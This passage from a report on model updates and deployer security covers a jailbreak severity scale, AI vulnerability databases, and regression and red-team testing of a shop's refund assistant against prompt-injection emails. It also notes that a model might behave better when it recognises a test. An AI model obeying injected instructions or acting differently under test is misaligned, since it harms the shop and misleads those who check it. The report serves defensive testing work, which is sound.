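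The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic retrained its cybersecurity classifier. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

Anthropic's public account of this weakness comes much closer to a CVE record than CERT/CC's notes do. It names the affected product, gives the dates, identifies the classifier as the part that changed, and reports the new block rate (over 99%) and the extra false alarms. It omits the classifier's version number and the number of attempts the 99% is based on, but Anthropic could have added both. A provider can therefore describe a weakness in a hosted model, and its repair, in useful detail. The record would need updating, though, because Anthropic says its classifiers may change again.

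#### Four axes and five levels

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Common tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
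| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task it works for | One vulnerability only | Many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

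The combined scores place a jailbreak at one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the provider cannot fix the problem quickly, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

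One of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find this flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If the same jailbreak makes a model do the same thing today, the gain is zero and the level is CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

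Measuring against current tools makes sense for governments, since a jailbreak adds no danger once other tools offer the same help, but it can mislead anyone tracking a model across updates. If a catalogue listed a jailbreak as CJS-3 in March and CJS-0 in December, a deployer might think the provider had fixed it, when the score had dropped because a rival released a model that gives the same help freely.

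A jailbreak's severity level can also rise when the model stays the same, because posting a secret jailbreak online raises its discoverability score. A public catalogue that described jailbreaks in detail would therefore make some of them more severe. Software has a similar problem, which researchers usually handle by waiting for a patch before they publish. Waiting is less effective for open-weight models because old copies stay in use.

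An update can also raise a weakness's rating, because an old jailbreak that still works on a more capable successor may give attackers help that the previous version couldn't provide. Each rating should therefore include a date and the version tested.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the draft as explicitly modelled on CVSS. But CVSS separates a flaw's basic severity from the current threat and the customer's circumstances, while the draft combines lasting features of a jailbreak and the current state of other tools in one score. Scoring them separately would make it easier to see whether the model or its surroundings had changed.

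The scale also isn't designed for the furniture shop's main worry. An email that tricks the assistant into giving an undeserved refund could cost the shop a great deal of money, but its capability gain would probably be zero because it doesn't help anybody write a cyberattack.

### Other databases and reporting schemes

Several other projects collect information about weaknesses in AI, but only some would help a deployer find out whether a particular version is affected or fixed.

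| Resource | What it collects | Affected versions | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE list | Individual flaws, mostly in software | Usually, with uneven quality | Often, though patch details may be missing |
| CERT/CC notes | Individual flaws, including a few jailbreaks | Not in the two jailbreak notes above | Only that vendors had changed or mitigated something |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Individual AI failures, sorted into a taxonomy | Depends on the report | Depends on the report |
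| OWASP's Top 10 for language models | Broad types of risk | No | General advice |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques used by attackers | No | General advice |
| Anthropic's HackerOne programme | Possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, sent to Anthropic | Covers one named model | Anthropic reviews the reports |

AVID is the nearest equivalent to a CVE list for models. It numbers its entries, and *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between vulnerability disclosure and AI security, cites two of them, 2023-V004 and 2023-V015. AVID's taxonomy sorts failures by the stage of development at which they arise, which helps researchers look for patterns. But an entry's number and category don't show whether a later update fixed the problem. Someone would have to test each new version and add the result to the entry, and providers have the best access for doing so.

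OWASP's list and ATLAS help security teams think of attacks they might otherwise have missed, and give people common names for those attacks. Because they describe types of attack rather than individual cases, they don't need to change when a provider releases a new model version, but they also can't show that the new version is worse.

Private reporting gives the details of a problem to people who can fix it, but not to attackers. Anthropic has opened its HackerOne programme to outside researchers. It has also promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that others can test them. *Position* argues that sharing information about incidents reduces harm and helps prevent new ones. Deployers get neither benefit unless the provider also publishes something, but it wouldn't have to publish the attack. The shop could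 act on a notice that a named snapshot was vulnerable to prompt injection when reading documents, that a filter change on a certain date had reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 2%, and that customers without the filter remained exposed.

Until providers publish notices like this, Keller recommends that organisations keep their own register of AI weaknesses and label each one with its OWASP or ATLAS category. Keller also warns that vendors will never patch some weaknesses, so the register should include any controls the organisation has added itself. For the shop, an entry might give the snapshot and filter settings it tested, the hidden instruction it used, the number of attempts that worked, and the date it began requiring staff approval for refunds.

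## Deciding whether to upgrade and what to test

There is no public catalogue where the furniture shop can check whether a new version of its model has lost a protection. Two simple rules would let the shop avoid investigating, but both rest on assumptions that often fail. One is to upgrade promptly, because newer versions are safer on average. The other is to stay on the version it has already tested.

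### "Newer versions are safer on average, so upgrade promptly"

Whether newer versions are safer on average depends on the kind of safety. There is good evidence that generated code has improved. In all seven model families that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested, the newest flagship wrote working, secure code more often than the first. Recent Claude models have also mostly become harder to hijack through hidden instructions. Jailbreak resistance has not improved as consistently. In the benchmark described earlier, agents broke rules more often after four of nine updates.

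An average improvement may not apply to a particular deployer. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares GPT-5.5 with its successors on 711 identical business workflows. Two of the newer models beat GPT-5.5 on most public tests of agents, yet every GPT-5.6 configuration scored lower on these workflows. Where GPT-5.5 had reliably succeeded and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two thirds of the failures were unnecessary extra actions or wrong values written to a record. An assistant that takes extra actions might pay the same refund twice, and the shop would lose money even if no attacker were involved. Toloka didn't study attacks here, and it promotes its own model rankings.

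The argument also depends on the shop's existing defences working with the new model. SplxAI's financial chatbot became much less secure when it ran GPT-4.1 with a prompt written for GPT-4o.

Finally, "promptly" assumes that waiting for test results costs more than the results are worth. Suppose the shop receives 50 malicious emails a week, and 4% of them succeed on the old version, which makes two a week. The shop thinks there is a 90% chance that the new version would cut this to one a week and a 10% chance that it would raise it to five. If it upgrades immediately, it should expect

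$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4$$

successful attacks a week, which is better than two. If it instead tests for two weeks and then uses whichever version is more secure, it should expect $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.1$ a week from then on. The delay costs 1.2 extra successful attacks and the test saves 0.3 a week, so the test pays for itself after four weeks. (This ignores staff time and assumes that the test always identifies the better version.)

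The answer changes if attackers are already exploiting the old version heavily. If 20 of their emails succeed each week, even the bad outcome of five a week with the new version would be an improvement, so a test couldn't change the decision. The shop should then switch at once, or turn off automatic refunds until it has finished testing.

### "Stay on the version you have tested"

One advantage of staying on the old version is that the organization knows its weaknesses and has built workarounds for them. But the provider can still change the filters and routing around a snapshot. Old test results also become less reassuring as attackers find new techniques, even if the model never changes.

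Staying also means going without improvements, such as Fable 5.1's stronger resistance to prompt injection in computer use.

Deployers that rent a model can't put off upgrading forever, because providers retire old versions. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) report in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that their employer, the customer-service software company Verint, has had to replace models roughly every 12 months. Only a deployer that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can keep using it indefinitely.

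Skipping a version doesn't always make the later upgrade worse. Xu and Wu found that performance got reliably worse on 15.0% of hard maths questions from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but on only 5.0% from the older GPT-5.4 directly to Sol. For following instructions, the figure was 13.3% for both upgrades. Some changes cancel out across two updates, so skipping one can save a round of testing without adding regressions. However, their study covers only one line of models and doesn't test attacks.

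The shop, then, mostly has to decide when to upgrade. It makes sense to stay on the tested version by default, start testing a successor well before the retirement date, and move early if the successor does better or the old version turns out to have a serious vulnerability.

### What deployers actually do

Many deployers seem to do much less than this. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved applications off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Kim matched 5,139 changes to official retirement notices, 3,933 of which concerned models that had already shut down. After correcting for irrelevant matches, Kim estimates that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date.

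Two people who read a sample classed 40% of the genuine late changes in it as repairs to a broken product and 45% as planned work with no mention of a fault. Popular projects changed no earlier than obscure ones, and projects that had already been through one retirement were just as likely to be late for the next.

Longer notice seems to help people move on time. About 89% of moves away from Anthropic's models, with 60 to 114 days' notice, were late, compared with 13% of moves away from an OpenAI interface with a year's notice. Moving off the OpenAI interface required rewriting code, not just changing a model name, which may also have encouraged people to plan.

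Only 4.5% of programmers' descriptions of these changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, and 11% of the changes added testing code. Some programmers will have tested without saying so, and companies with private code may be more careful than the public projects Kim studied. Still, these figures give little reason to think that security testing is routine when a model changes.

Casey and colleagues describe how Verint tested models before replacing Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They used the old model as the standard for acceptable quality and ran the candidates on 451 questions. Testing every candidate manually would have been too expensive, so an automated judge marked most answers, and three people graded 146 of them to measure the judge's mistakes.

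The best judge accepted 90.5% of correct answers on Verint's own questions, but also 37.5% of wrong ones. If a model's true share of correct answers is $r$, such a judge will report

$$m = 0.905\,r + 0.375\,(1-r)$$

so a rise of 5 percentage points in the reported share means that the true share rose by about $5 / 0.53 = 9.4$ points. Without this correction, a tester would see only about half of any improvement or decline. Casey and colleagues used a more elaborate version that also allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

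Verint compared models on correctness, the share of questions they declined to answer, writing style, speed and cost. Its initial vetting covered privacy and compliance risks, but none of the six steps it describes involves attacking the model. A deployer who followed this procedure could therefore miss a drop in resistance to prompt injection.

### The support assistant's upgrade, step by step

If the provider announces that it will retire the shop's snapshot in 60 days, the shop should first record how the old version behaves, because it can't do so after the shutdown. The test emails should include past attacks, attacks that have always failed, and ordinary requests that the assistant should handle. For each email, the shop saves the reply, any attempted refund, the settings, and the name of the model that actually answered. The shop can then compare the new version with this record, though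 the only attacks it covers are those that somebody has thought of.

Next, the shop runs both versions on the same emails in the same week, with a dummy refund tool that records requests without paying them. It changes only the model at this stage, so that a new prompt or filter doesn't affect the comparison. It runs each email several times because outputs vary. The test shows which known attacks the new version no longer resists. It misses unfamiliar attacks, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would with customers.

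With 300 emails, ten runs each and two versions, the test takes 6,000 requests. At an assumed two cents each, that costs $120. If an employee checks one verdict in ten and spends a minute on each, the checking takes ten hours, and their time probably costs more than the requests. Xu and Wu ran a much larger study, making 135,000 requests over two weeks to compare three models.

The shop then lists the negative flips by type, such as refunds triggered by hidden instructions, disclosures of another customer's details and duplicate payments. It does the same for ordinary requests that the assistant no longer handles properly. It should check what the dummy tool recorded as well as what the assistant wrote, since the assistant can refuse a refund in its reply and still issue it. Sorting the flips shows whether an overall improvement hides a serious decline in one area, but not why the decline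 happened. If a type has only two or three cases, the result may be noise, so the shop should add more cases of that type and run them again.

A skilled tester should also spend a day attacking each version with new emails, making the same number of attempts on both. This can reveal weaknesses that a fixed list misses, especially if the new version has learned to recognise well-known attacks. The result depends on the tester's skill, though, and someone who spends a month on it may succeed where the tester failed.

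If the new version does badly, the shop can try rewriting the system prompt, as SplxAI did, but this doesn't always help. Verint found that its old prompt worked surprisingly well on new models, and that neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved it for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. However, Verint was testing for correct answers, not resistance to attacks. Any rewrite can also cause regressions, so the shop has to repeat the earlier tests afterwards.

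Once the new version passes, the shop gives it a small share of real traffic, say 5% of customers. This is a good way to catch everyday problems that the test emails didn't include, such as unusual requests or replies that the shop's software can't read, but a poor way to catch attacks. If 50 malicious emails arrive each week, about ten will reach the new version in four weeks. If the new version fails against 10% of them, the shop has a 65% chance of seeing at least one successful attack. With the old version, which fails against 4%, the chance would be 34%. Four weeks with no successful attacks, or with one, would therefore be little evidence of whether the new version is less secure.

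Finally, the shop needs a way to return to the old model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the lack of one among the weaknesses of deployed systems. The shop should keep the old model's name, prompt and filter settings together so that it can restore them all at once. Kim found that 94% of the changes in the GitHub study required editing the program itself because the model's name was written into it. Keeping the name in a separate settings file makes the switch much faster.

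Returning to the old model doesn't recover refunds that the assistant has already paid, and it stops being possible on that model's retirement date. The shop should therefore finish the upgrade several weeks before then. After the retirement date, its emergency option is to disable the assistant's tools or hand conversations to staff. Zang recommends both when a deployer detects an attack.

The software should also report errors openly. In about 8% of the genuine migrations that people checked in Kim's study, the application had hidden its retired model's failure. For example, one app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

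### Protections that don't depend on the model

An update poses less risk to the shop if the shop's own software limits what the assistant can do. Under Zang's rule, the model proposes actions and the deployer's system approves and carries them out. The protections in this table follow this rule.

| Protection | What it stops | What can still get through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can open only the orders of the customer who is logged in | Disclosure of other customers' addresses | Misuse of that customer's own orders | Programming time; the assistant can't help with a gift that somebody else ordered |
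| Ordinary code checks that the order exists, is recent and unrefunded, and cost at least the amount requested | Invented orders, duplicate payments and inflated amounts | A false story about a real order | Programming time, and an update whenever the tools change |
| Staff approve each refund | Most other undeserved refunds | Convincing lies, and mistakes by tired staff | Nearly seven hours a week for 200 refunds at two minutes each |
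| A daily limit on total refunds | Very large losses | Losses below the limit | Some customers wait on busy days |

These protections still work after an update because they don't rely on the model's judgement. If an injected instruction causes the new version to try to refund an order that doesn't exist, the code rejects the request as before. Staff approval is slightly less independent of the model, because the assistant might write a persuasive summary of a fraudulent claim, so staff should look at the order itself.

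Suppose the checks stop 95% of the undeserved refunds that the assistant requests. If an update raised successful manipulations from two a week to five, undeserved payments would rise from about one every ten weeks to one every four. The shop would still be worse off, but it would have time to notice the increase. Attackers who learn how the checks work may get more than 5% through, which is a reason to have the daily limit too.

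Other protections, such as refusals, instructions in the system prompt, and the assistant's ability to recognise a suspicious email, depend on a model. Filters that use a separate model don't weaken just because the main model changes, but they can change at other times. Zang advises against treating either refusals or built-in filters as a security boundary.

Model-dependent protections are cheap to run and rarely inconvenience honest customers. Their main drawback is that the shop has to retest them after each update. They are also hard to replace when the text itself is harmful, such as an abusive reply or dangerous advice about a wood preservative. Permission settings can't stop such messages unless the shop has staff read every message before it goes out. The shop could reasonably skip some refund tests if its code checks are strict, but it would still have to test what the assistant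 says to customers.

### What providers must disclose about a changed model

The shop could test more efficiently if the provider told it what had changed. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep documentation and share some of it with companies that build on those models. A code of practice, published in final form on July 10, 2025, sets out how providers can comply. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the code as voluntary, so its detailed commitments apply only to providers that sign it, although the Act's own duties apply more widely.

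The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces text that requires signatories to update their documentation when the information in it changes, including for "updated versions of the same model", and to keep earlier editions until ten years after the model's release. Companies that build on the model can also ask for further information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations. The provider should answer within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, but it can protect trade secrets.

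The code includes a standard form for this documentation. According to IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form*, providers should give companies like the shop the items meant for them without waiting for a request, while regulators have to ask for theirs. The law firm Freshfields lists the form's categories, which include the model's properties, permitted uses, training process, data, computing power and energy consumption. No category compares security results with the previous version. The shop could ask whether resistance to prompt injection had fallen, and it would have a good case for needing to know, but the code doesn't guarantee it a measured result. If a changed filter doesn't affect any of the recorded information, the provider might not have to update the form.

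California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). It requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), every report must give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

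Large developers decide how much change counts as substantial, but they must describe their criteria in a published safety framework. A small revision that made refund fraud easier might not count. Even if it did, the report would only have to cover catastrophic risks, which don't include refund fraud.

SB 53 may not cover many models. According to the National Law Review, the law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Kaplan (2026) states in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less computing than that. backslashN (2026) reports a clarification in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes post-training, though another commenter thinks the largest models, Fable and Mythos, may exceed the threshold.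 Anthropic publishes system cards for its major models anyway, but SB 53 may not entitle deployers of smaller models to a report.

According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the idea behind the law is that companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. The law wasn't meant to give deployers test data. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency and incident reporting for frontier models.

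Neither the EU's form nor SB 53 gives the shop anything it can test against directly, such as attack examples, success rates under stated conditions or a list of regressions. Providers' voluntary system cards sometimes contain more. Anthropic's comparison of prompt injection results for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is useful, but the shop can't repeat the tests without the attacks.

### Reasons for withholding the details

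Providers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information, and SB 53 allows them to remove details to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

The most serious reason for a provider to withhold details is that they could help attackers. If a provider announced that its new version was easier to persuade with fake professional requests, more people would try them, and deployers might not be able to respond in time. Silence gives limited protection, though, because attackers can test the model themselves, as FAR.AI did when it tried an old public jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It would also leave thousands of deployers each searching for every weakness, when an attacker needs to find only one. A provider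 could reasonably wait until it has added a filter or given deployers time to act, then publish success rates by type of attack without the attacks themselves.

Publishing the test cases would also make them less useful, because later models might be trained on them. That is a good reason to keep current cases private, but not to hide the results. A provider could release old cases after replacing them, so that deployers could run them on their own systems.

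Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding these figures. Competitors might benefit from a description of how a model was trained, but they would learn little about that from the share of attacks that succeed against it. Unfavourable figures could put off customers, yet Anthropic has published results in which an older, less capable model resisted some attacks better than its newest one. Santos de Moura and colleagues ask providers to report security scores alongside scores for working code, and to compare each version with its predecessor for every type of weakness. Deployers would then know what to test first, and providers would not have to publish any working attacks.

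Confidential notices would work for a few large customers, and the EU code already lets providers share information under confidentiality rules. But a provider that sells access to almost anyone can't easily notify every deployer without also notifying some attackers.
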